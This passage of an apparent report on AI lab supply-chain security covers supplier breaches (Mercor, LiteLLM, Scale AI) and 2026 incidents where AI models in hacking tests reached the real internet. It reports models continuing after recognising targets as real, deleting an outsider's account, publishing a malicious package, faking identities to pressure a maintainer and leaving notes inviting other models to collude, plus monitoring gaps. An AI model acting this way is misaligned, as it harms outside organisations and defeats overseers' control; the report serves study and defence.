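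These losses are also hard to undo. A lab can replace a stolen password in minutes. It can also rewrite a stolen guideline, but models trained on the old version stay in use for months, and the thief still knows how they were taught to behave. The theft of personal data mainly hurts the contractors, but it can also harm the lab. A criminal with an expert's passport and a recording of the expert's job interview has much of what is needed to apply for labelling work under the expert's name.

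One supplier may hold such material for several competing labs at once, and suppliers use some of the same software. Suppose a lab has 20 suppliers, each with a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If all 20 suppliers use the same library and breaches come only through it, the chance is 2%, but all 20 are breached in the same week. The expected number of breaches is 0.4 a year either way. The second case is much harder to cope with, because the lab has no safe supplier to move the work to.

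### What Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and a spokesman confirmed the pause and an investigation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI also investigated but continued its current projects with Mercor. Anthropic declined to comment.

Later accounts conflict on whether Meta still works with Mercor. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has ended its work with Mercor because of a security review. Mercor said in a June statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the last few months. Both can be true only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab, or if Meta left after the statement. Mercor was also trying to reassure customers with the statement. Still, if most of the large labs sent it more work within three months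 of the breach, they must have judged the damage tolerable or found Mercor hard to replace.

A lab that pauses its work with a supplier limits how much more of its data is exposed, but it can't recover what was already stolen. Meta's decision makes more sense as protection against a second theft, since nobody outside Mercor could be sure at the time that the intruder had gone. Contractors lose work during a pause, and several have sued Mercor over the breach and other ways the company used their data.

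### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Data stolen from Mercor may have helped outsiders reach an Anthropic model. In April 2026, people used Claude Mythos Preview without Anthropic's permission through a supplier's environment. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Press reports link the episode to a contractor's access and to naming patterns the outsiders had learned from the Mercor data.

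If the reports are right, the contractor's access mattered more than the system names. Knowing what a company calls its systems should not give anyone access to them, but it can save a person who already has some access a lot of searching. A list of names would look harmless in almost any review of a breach, and Mercor could be right by volume that the effect on clients was "very limited" and still have missed this risk. Reviewers assess how much the thieves took and how sensitive each item is, but they are much worse at judging how useful an item is to someone who holds another piece.

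In this episode, access through a supplier also bypassed the checks that Anthropic applies to its own customers. A lab can verify every approved user's passport and still not know who is using its model at a supplier, because it has left that check to the supplier. Using a model through someone else's access is less serious than copying it, because the lab can revoke the access but cannot take back a copy. But a few days with a model that is good at hacking could be enough to find flaws in other people's software, and whoever found them would still know about them after the lab closed the account.

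### Scale AI, Mixpanel and Fireworks AI

Outsiders did not always need to break in to read a supplier's files. In June 2025, Business Insider found 85 publicly accessible Scale AI Google Docs about projects for clients including Google, Meta and xAI. Contractors come and go quickly, and open links avoid having to give each newcomer access, but people who have left a project or never worked on it can read the documents too. They are also hard to detect, because they look like any other reader, whereas a stolen password usually leaves at least a suspicious login to investigate. Scale responded by switching off public sharing.

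The other two companies did no safety work for labs, but their breaches illustrate how supplier access works in general. Mixpanel measured how people used the website where developers manage their OpenAI accounts. In November 2025, an attacker exported data that included these customers' names and email addresses. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said that the attacker did not get chats, passwords or the keys that customers use to access its models. The damage was modest mainly because Mixpanel held so little data, but a fraudster could still use the names and addresses to write a more convincing email about a customer's OpenAI account.

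Fireworks AI runs AI models for other companies. In October 2026, attackers used credentials stolen from Fireworks to open data stores that belonged to its clients. An inventory of Fireworks' own computers would therefore have missed most of the risk. If a supplier processes data where the client keeps it, stolen credentials can expose everything in the client's store, even though the supplier may hold very few copies itself and look safe on a security questionnaire.

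| Supplier | What outsiders could get | How they got it | What a client could do once it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Contractors' personal data and some client information | Credentials stolen through LiteLLM | Stop sending material, and replace any credentials Mercor held |
| Supplier with access to Mythos Preview | Use of a restricted model | A contractor's access, according to reports | Close the access |
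| Scale AI | Instructions and other project documents | A link | Ask Scale to close the documents |
| Mixpanel | Customers' contact details | A break-in at Mixpanel | Stop sending data, and warn customers |
| Fireworks AI | Clients' own data stores | Stolen credentials | Replace the credentials |

A supplier's size is a weak predictor of how bad its breach will be. Mercor was worth $10 billion and held passports, so it was an obvious target. The environment through which people reached Mythos Preview may have held hardly any data. To rank Mixpanel and Fireworks in roughly the right order, a lab would need to count what each could access as well as how much confidential material it stored.

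### How long a stolen key keeps working

Once a thief has a working credential, the damage depends on how long it stays valid. That time is the sum of three delays: how long the supplier takes to notice the theft, how long it then takes to tell the lab, and how long someone then takes to revoke the credential. The lab directly controls only the last delay, and only for credentials it issued.

Thieves can exploit stolen credentials quickly. Hartman describes an investigation by Wiz, a cloud security company, which found that TeamPCP uses a program to test which stolen credentials still work. Within 24 hours of confirming one, the group starts to map the victim's cloud accounts, looking for databases, file stores and running software. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but by its own dates the intruder had access, continuously or on and off, for up to seven days.

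The second delay was at Mixpanel, which took 16 days after detecting the attack to give OpenAI the affected dataset. Until then OpenAI could hardly tell which customers to warn. A supplier can send a useful warning on the first day, because a client can revoke keys and alert its staff before it knows the details. The list of what the thief took can follow, since investigators need time to establish it and a hasty list may be wrong. Mercor did roughly this with its contractors, emailing them in early April and writing to those affected from 25 June, 87 days after the intruder's last access. In between, contractors knew that something had happened but not whether it involved their passports.

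The third delay should be the easiest to shorten, but Aqua and LiteLLM both failed to do so. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but left some of the old ones working, which made the attack of 19 March possible. It contained that attack within about three hours, but the attackers returned on 22 March with more malicious copies of Trivy and published some of Aqua's internal code. Aqua's commercial products appear to have been unaffected because the company builds them on entirely separate systems.

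LiteLLM then suffered a second attack in October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental tool. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and put the key on a list to be revoked, but nobody revoked it. An attacker used it to enter the tool 136 days later, on 10 October.

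The attacker found a second, far more powerful credential inside. The tool needed permission to propose code changes, and someone had given it a token from the account of the person who owned all of LiteLLM's code repositories, so the attacker could now change anything in them. Over the next 11 days, the attacker also stole tokens from two engineers, probably to make the activity look like ordinary teamwork. LiteLLM normally required each release to be approved from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That same week, it had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could issue a release. The attacker used one stolen token to request the release and another to approve it.

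After the March attack, LiteLLM announced that it would move to short-lived publishing credentials and isolate the parts of its pipeline from one another. Those changes addressed the way the first attackers got in, but the October attacker came through an experimental side project. This time the official container images were malicious too, so customers who had been protected in March by using those images were not protected in October.

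The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, and PyPI stopped distributing it at 13:23. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach through this release. Australian police have charged two men they believe belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack.

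After the October release, the attacker first tried stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models each account could use. Criminals do this to run AI models at someone else's expense. It also affects the labs, because whoever uses a stolen account appears to be the customer who passed the checks. If that person asks for help with an attack, the lab's filters may still catch the request, but a ban would fall on the account's owner. The testing began about four and a half hours after the upload, so once the package was removed from PyPI, a customer had less than three hours to find out about it and replace every key the machine could reach.

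## What went wrong when outside testers ran cyberattack tests?

In 2026, AI models attacked real companies during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all hired Irregular to run such tests, and its test environments were connected to the internet when they should not have been. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, and they tried to deceive real people.

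### Why labs hire outsiders and turn safeguards off

Outside testers give a lab independent review and more varied scenarios than it could build alone, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, one such tester, usually has about 48 to 72 hours before a release to run thousands of simulations on at least the new model and another for comparison, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

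Testers usually switch off the lab's filters for hacking tests because the filters would leave them little to measure. When Anthropic ran its production filters over the transcripts of three incidents, they triggered almost immediately, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. The models still had their safety training, but training is much less dependable than a sealed network.

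### How the open connection came to light

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The environment was OpenAI's own, and Irregular was not involved. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records for similar incidents.

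Anthropic started its review on 23 July, saw signs that Claude had reached the internet, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. Four of the six involved attacks on the same company. All six involved Irregular's evaluation environment.

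Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of finding an attack.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the attacks. Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed them either, although the earliest dated from April.

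Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering files for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, so a route to the internet had existed for about six months before anyone noticed.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. According to Anthropic, the review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly strong evidence against a fifth serious case, but it doesn't rule out milder ones, and the first scan may have missed some relevant transcripts.

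### Four incidents in seven runs

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without success, then found a real company with almost the same name and attacked it. It downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account. The model attacked the same company in three other runs. In all four runs, it recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but carried on.

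Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its exercise that mentioned a nonexistent software package. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the same public site that had carried the tampered versions of LiteLLM in March. It needed an email address to register an account, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The package was online for less than an hour and ran on 15 systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

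The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic has not released. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model searched for the target, scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into one company's application. Later it recognised that the company was real and stopped.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it got into an outside organisation's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model had used up its allowance of text.

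In three of the four incidents, the model turned to real systems after it had failed to solve its exercise or lost access to its target. Testers can't avoid hard exercises, but they can allow the model to stop. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task if the environment failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target.

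### What Anthropic and Irregular missed

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company has publicly explained who misunderstood what, but several checks could have prevented the attacks or cut them short.

| What went wrong | Who could have caught it | A check that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The internet was reachable | Irregular and Anthropic | Trying to reach an outside address from every machine before the first run |
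| A fictional company shared its name with a real domain | Irregular | Checking the name again before each round of tests |
| The instructions set no limits on where to look | Anthropic | Listing the systems the model may attack |
| Nobody was watching for internet access during the runs | Irregular and Anthropic | An alarm for any outside connection |
| The model could not abandon the task (January) | Anthropic | Testing the command |

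The open network should have been the easiest problem to find. The attacks were rare, but the internet connection was part of the setup, so testing the network could have revealed it before any model misbehaved. The test would have had to include every machine. The research model reached the internet through its target machines, so checking only the machine it started on might have shown nothing wrong. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that blocking internet access is a matter of "basic control measures".

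Irregular says it normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one. It missed this domain because the domain was not widely known. A name can also pass the check and become a problem later if someone registers a matching domain.

It is less clear how much a list of permitted targets would have helped. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly explained what was in scope. Its later experiments with Mythos 5 are less encouraging. Researchers replayed the run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. A rule at the start might work better, because the model would not yet have committed to a plan. But this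 run lasted almost 1,900 actions, and the model might not have kept following the rule for that long.

As Irregular points out, live monitoring is difficult because a model in a hacking test is supposed to behave suspiciously, so most tools flag its legitimate moves too. But if the environment should have no internet connection, a monitor doesn't need to judge what the model is doing, because any contact with an outside address is a fault. Mythos 5 reached the internet at around its 30th action and published the package at around its 1,400th, so even a slow response to an alarm would probably have prevented the worst of it.

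### What Irregular, OpenAI and Meta said

Irregular told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. According to OpenAI, one of its models had mistaken a real website for its fictional target because the two shared a name. The model exploited a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

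Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. It said "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had inadvertently given its model internet access, according to a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026). The model, Muse Spark 1.1, then exploited a vulnerability at another company. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model also changed that company's internal systems. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that Meta had not confirmed those changes or released a full incident report.

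Meta blamed its supplier in its statement, whereas Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it were responsible. In a letter to Meta that month, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked about Meta's own role, including its containment, its monitoring and how it approves tests with reduced safeguards. Those questions are reasonable because, even if Irregular misconfigured the network, Meta chose to have a model tested there with its safeguards lowered.

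Irregular plays down the number of incidents, saying that all the public disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario and was fixed before 30 July. In that scenario, the model helps a malicious employee get at a company's data. Irregular gave the models the target's name and internal addresses, but in a handful of runs the models targeted the real domain instead. Irregular also says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and that it has no evidence that any customer's systems were breached.

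Irregular's claim about a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents and another exercise for the fourth. Irregular may be counting only the attacks on companies whose names resembled the fictional one, since it says its post focuses mainly on those. More published evidence supports Anthropic's account, including a transcript of the Mythos 5 run. The difference matters because Irregular could easily change one unlucky name, but if several exercises had an open connection, the fault probably lay in how Irregular and its customers set up and checked networks in general.

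Irregular was also slow to say how many customers the problem had affected. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked whether the three known labs were the only ones, but a spokesperson declined to go into detail. Irregular later wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", which suggests that there were no others, but it didn't say so outright.

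It does confirm that the attacks on the real domain involved several customers' models. During its own attack, Opus 4.7 found accounts on the company's system with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI models had left there.

### From a faulty setup to a faulty model

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its makers intend. Anthropic had told the models to hack and wrongly told them that they had no internet access. It thought the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

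By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had behaved badly too, showing biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

The best evidence for biased reasoning comes from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the material the model had seen during its attack, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly treated only about 1% of it as real. So Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, but rarely did so during the attack.

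Mythos 5 might not have stopped even if it had recognised that its target was real. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, roughly the same as before. It gave up its original route to publishing the package only when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet.

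The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring after Anthropic replayed the run from the same point. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but Anthropic can no longer cite this run as evidence that newer models stop when they should.

Opus 4.7 differed in that it identified the company as real but treated its access as permitted. When Anthropic added a notice to the company's system that access was not allowed, the share of replays in which the model touched the system fell from about 69% to 23%. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. For this model, at least, clear instructions would probably have prevented most of the harm.

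Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The other was trained without them and was also discouraged from asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because staff found it more usable and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. The company did not trace the model's behaviour to any one cause in its training, but it now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that likely contributed.

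The September view is more convincing than the July one because it rests on experiments as well as the models' own explanations, and because it is more embarrassing for Anthropic. It shifts some of the blame from a setup the company shared with a supplier to the company's own product. Its weaknesses are that AI models did much of the grading and that most replays started after the model had already committed to a bad course of action.

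Both the evaluation supply chain and the models' behavior were at fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that this is a supply chain problem and not four independent model failures. Anthropic does believe that the attacks would not have happened in an isolated environment, so better work by the supplier or the lab would have protected the victims. But the open connection only made the attacks possible, and a better-behaved model would have left strangers' systems alone.

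A tester also can't count on the next model being better. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or planting malicious code. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary tests, because the AI running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did so only after correctly saying that the environment was fake. Even so, a third of runs is far too many for a tester to rely on the model to stay in bounds.

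### Still no independent account

Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. METR would be independent of both companies, although it also tests Anthropic's models regularly. The initial term was eight weeks and would probably have ended in November, but the two sides can extend it.

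As of early December 2026, METR does not seem to have published its findings on the incidents. Two other METR publications about Anthropic are easy to mistake for them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a report that Anthropic wrote. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

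Irregular promised a white paper on how to run hacking tests safely, but that does not seem to have come out either. METR's delay is easy to excuse, since Anthropic said METR could take as long as it needed with its report. The missing white paper is harder to excuse because labs have kept testing new models in the meantime. Without it, the public has little more than a blog post from the company that ran the environment.

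### The UK institute's test, with the internet on

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated networks as settings for hacking tests. It ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. AISI had turned off the labs' filters and given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert rather than on any technical barrier.

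Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or about 21%, which is thousands of times the rate in Anthropic's review. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's covers many different models and exercises. But the difference is a good reason not to take much comfort from Irregular's figure of one in 10,000. An average over easy exercises and older models is a poor guide to what a new model will do in a hard exercise with an open connection.

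| | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Unintended | Deliberate |
| What the models knew about it | They had been told there was none | They could use it, with no clear limits on how |
| Who noticed first | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | AISI's security team |
| Time before anyone noticed | About six months after the first known attack | Up to three days |
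| Known runs that went wrong | 7 of Anthropic's, plus an unknown number of OpenAI's and Meta's | 10 of 122 |

AISI noticed the problem because one model was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because nothing was monitoring the test itself. If the model had avoided Tor, the activity might have gone on for longer.

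AISI's instructions were more specific than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI, they listed the networks the models could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. They didn't cover what the models could do on the rest of the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going out of bounds. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some models misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

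AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. This may be the most useful lesson for other testers, because AISI was following what had been common practice, whereas an ordinary check could have caught Irregular's mistake. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Semafor that even a tester who follows every best practice probably needs new ones.

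AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI could resume most testing, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. That month, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance that tells organisations to verify containment before they resume.

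### Attackers at METR

Testers also have to guard against intruders, because their access to unreleased models makes them worth attacking. METR (2026) describes two security incidents it had that year and considers both near-misses.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app that controlled the agents was largely written by AI, and a fault in it silently turned off the login page, so anyone on the internet could use the app for several days. An attacker found the app and asked an agent for the key it used to access an AI company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run up about $600,000 in usage.

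METR did not notice because its own tests also use models heavily and often produce strange errors. The AI company had given it the usage for free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it, and it could not set a spending limit on the key. The damage was small because the researcher had no access to sensitive material and the key worked only for models already public.

The second incident was potentially more serious. In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to access advanced models. They tried stolen passwords, sent fake messages to staff and scanned METR's public services. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a way to query one of its databases open to the public. A bug made it possible to read unpublished test results, and the database contained some sensitive model data that should not have been there.

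METR took most of its public services offline after the tip. A few days later, it put the faulty one back online without spotting the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found the bug and told METR, which paid a reward. The hackers had probed the same service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or seen any private data.

METR deserves credit for publishing this, since nobody outside would otherwise have known. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal ones. Still, an organisation that labs trust with unreleased models did not notice for three weeks that a key had been stolen, and it learned about its most dangerous bug from a stranger. Small research groups may find it hard to defend themselves against attackers who want what the labs have given them.

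METR has also started to check whether models attacked outsiders during its own tests. In August it reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of this.

### When three labs share one tester

Irregular says its software serves several leading labs, so a fault in it can affect all of them. Suppose each tester has a 5% chance of a serious failure each year. If three labs use the same tester and its failure affects every customer, the chance that all three labs are affected in the same year is 5%. If each lab has its own tester and the failures are independent, the chance is 0.05³, or 0.0125%, which is 400 times lower.

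| | One shared tester | Three independent testers |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs affected | 5% | 0.0125% |
| At least one lab affected | 5% | 14.3% |
| Average number of labs affected | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Labs that share a tester, like suppliers that share a software library, can all be affected by the same fault. Using separate testers doesn't change the average number of faulty tests, but it makes it much more likely that at least one lab still has a sound test. Similar results from three labs that share a tester are therefore weak confirmation of one another.

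Separate testers may fail together, like moderation filters from different companies, because they use some of the same tools. Frontier Security, an American firm, used AISI's software to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. ComplexDiscovery reports that the model copied the answers from GitHub, which Frontier had left reachable so the test could install software. The mistake was in Frontier's network settings, but a fault in the shared software could have affected every tester that used it.

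Even a small shared risk removes most of the benefit of hiring different companies. Suppose each of the three testers still has a 5% chance of failing, but this includes a 1% chance of a fault in a tool they all use. The chance that all three fail together is then about 1%, or 80 times the figure for fully independent testers.

One advantage of a shared tester is that a discovery by one customer can protect the others. OpenAI heard about the problem two days after Anthropic told Irregular. Semafor reports that Irregular then cut off internet access for all the models it tests. With three separate testers, other labs might not have learned of Anthropic's discovery until Anthropic published it. But Anthropic could have warned Irregular sooner. It found signs of trouble and stopped its own tests on 23 July, but didn't tell Irregular until the 27th. Neither company has said whether other labs'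 models kept running in the faulty environment during those four days.

Models from different labs can also interfere with one another when they share a tester. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another lab's model had left in public. Mythos 5 left messages inviting other models to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later runs found and used them. A lab can't be sure how much of the behaviour in such a result came from its own model and how much from what a competitor's model had left behind.

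## Do suppliers and paid evaluators have reasons to mislead?

Suppliers and paid evaluators often have reasons to mislead. A lab usually chooses its suppliers, pays them and can drop them, but it can't easily see how good their work is. Most suppliers could take advantage of this without lying outright. For example, a labelling firm can skip a check that nobody will miss, and an evaluator can describe a worrying result mildly.

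### How the incentive works

Suppose a labelling supplier could save $200,000 a year by no longer having a second person check its labels. If the lab found out, it would leave, costing the supplier $1 million in future profits. Skipping the checks is therefore profitable if the chance of the lab finding out is below 20%, because the expected loss is then less than $200,000. A larger contract gives the supplier more to lose, but this deters it only if the lab has some chance of noticing.

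An evaluator can lose a client by writing an accurate but critical report. Let *V* be the value to the evaluator of future access to a lab's models, and *d* the extra chance of losing that access after a critical report. If the evaluator softens the report, there is a chance *q* that someone exposes this and does damage *R* to the evaluator's reputation. The evaluator has an incentive to soften the report when *dV* is greater than *qR*. *V* is large for an evaluator that depends on one lab. If most of the evidence is confidential, *q* is small, because few outsiders can compare the report with what the evaluator saw.

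A lab can get lenient reports even when every evaluator is honest. Three evaluators might have a 90%, 70% and 30% chance of flagging the same borderline problem because they disagree about what counts as a problem. A lab that keeps hiring the most lenient of them would hear about the problem 30% of the time, compared with about 63% if somebody picked the evaluator at random.

A labelling supplier that does careless work harms the lab, so the lab has good reason to check. But if an evaluator is too lenient with a model, that may suit the lab while misleading everyone else. This conflict is harder to fix because the lab is in the best position to catch the evaluator but may have little reason to try.

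### What each kind of supplier earns money from

Labelling suppliers earn more by delivering more labels. A supplier that finds a batch of spam may already have paid the workers, and it can't bill for a batch it throws away. It may be tempted to deliver the batch anyway, especially near a deadline.

Identity checkers earn a fee per check, whether or not the result is right, so they have a reason to recommend more checks than the lab needs. The lab soon hears from genuine customers who were refused, but it rarely hears about a forged passport that got through. A supplier that wants to keep the contract therefore has a reason to set its threshold for accepting people too low. It gains little from falsifying any one result, so leniency and overselling are probably bigger risks than fraud.

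Companies that sell moderation filters compete on benchmark scores and can choose which scores to show. Suppose a filter's results on ten tests average 80 points and vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3. The best of the ten will typically be about 84.6. A supplier that advertises only that result is reporting a real score, but a buyer should expect something closer to 80. Suppliers can also easily train on public tests, deliberately or by accident.

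Even an evaluator that charges nothing depends on the lab for access to its models and, for deeper work, to internal data and staff interviews. Without that access, it has much less to publish, and donors have less reason to support it. A commercial tester such as Irregular can lose both its access and its fees.

### A trial with pollution auditors

The best experimental evidence on these incentives comes from a two-year trial with factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

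The system already had safeguards against false reporting. Auditors could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke the certificate of anyone who filed false reports. But plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, would have cost about 40,000. For what plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

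The researchers worked with the regulator to change the terms for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picked the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew about | A random 20% of readings |
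| Pay linked to accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, or back-checks. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors for the same work. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the colleges had an 89% chance of checking at least one of ten invented readings.

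In the second year, the researchers scored each auditor's accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks. They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500. The average fee was still 45,000.

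Under the usual system, many false readings were just below the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Auditors in the reformed system reported noticeably more pollution. The plants they audited then cut emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Comparing each of these firms' work under the two systems gave the same result, so the reform didn't simply attract more honest auditors.

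The researchers introduced most of the changes as a package, so the trial can't separate their individual effects. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could still bribe an auditor who was paid a higher fee. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win work by being known for leniency. And random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover a proper audit.

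### What carries over to AI

The same firm can be honest under one contract and dishonest under another, because its behaviour depends partly on how the client pays and checks it. Vetting a supplier once is therefore not enough for an AI lab.

A lab can also treat a low price as a warning, as the researchers did. If a careful comparison of two answers takes ten minutes and the worker earns $30 an hour, the label costs $5 before overheads. A supplier that offers it for $3 must be spending less time or paying lower wages. The supplier may have an honest explanation, but the lab should ask for it.

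Other parts of the trial are harder to copy. A back-checker in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and compare both readings with a legal limit. No such standard exists for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field has no settled way to measure that risk, and that labs' claims are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. Two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions from the same data, so disagreement between evaluators would be weak evidence that either was cheating.

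Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to choose from. Very few organisations can assess an unreleased frontier model, and choosing evaluators at random could do more harm than good if it sometimes selected an unqualified one. Gujarat's regulator could also have a plant's electricity cut off, whereas an evaluator that a lab invites in voluntarily has no comparable power.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, so there is no good reason to expect the same reforms to cut misleading AI evaluations by 80%. But it would be foolish to assume that AI evaluators are unaffected by incentives that had such a large effect on trained engineers and chemists.

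### Suppliers that a rival owns or also serves

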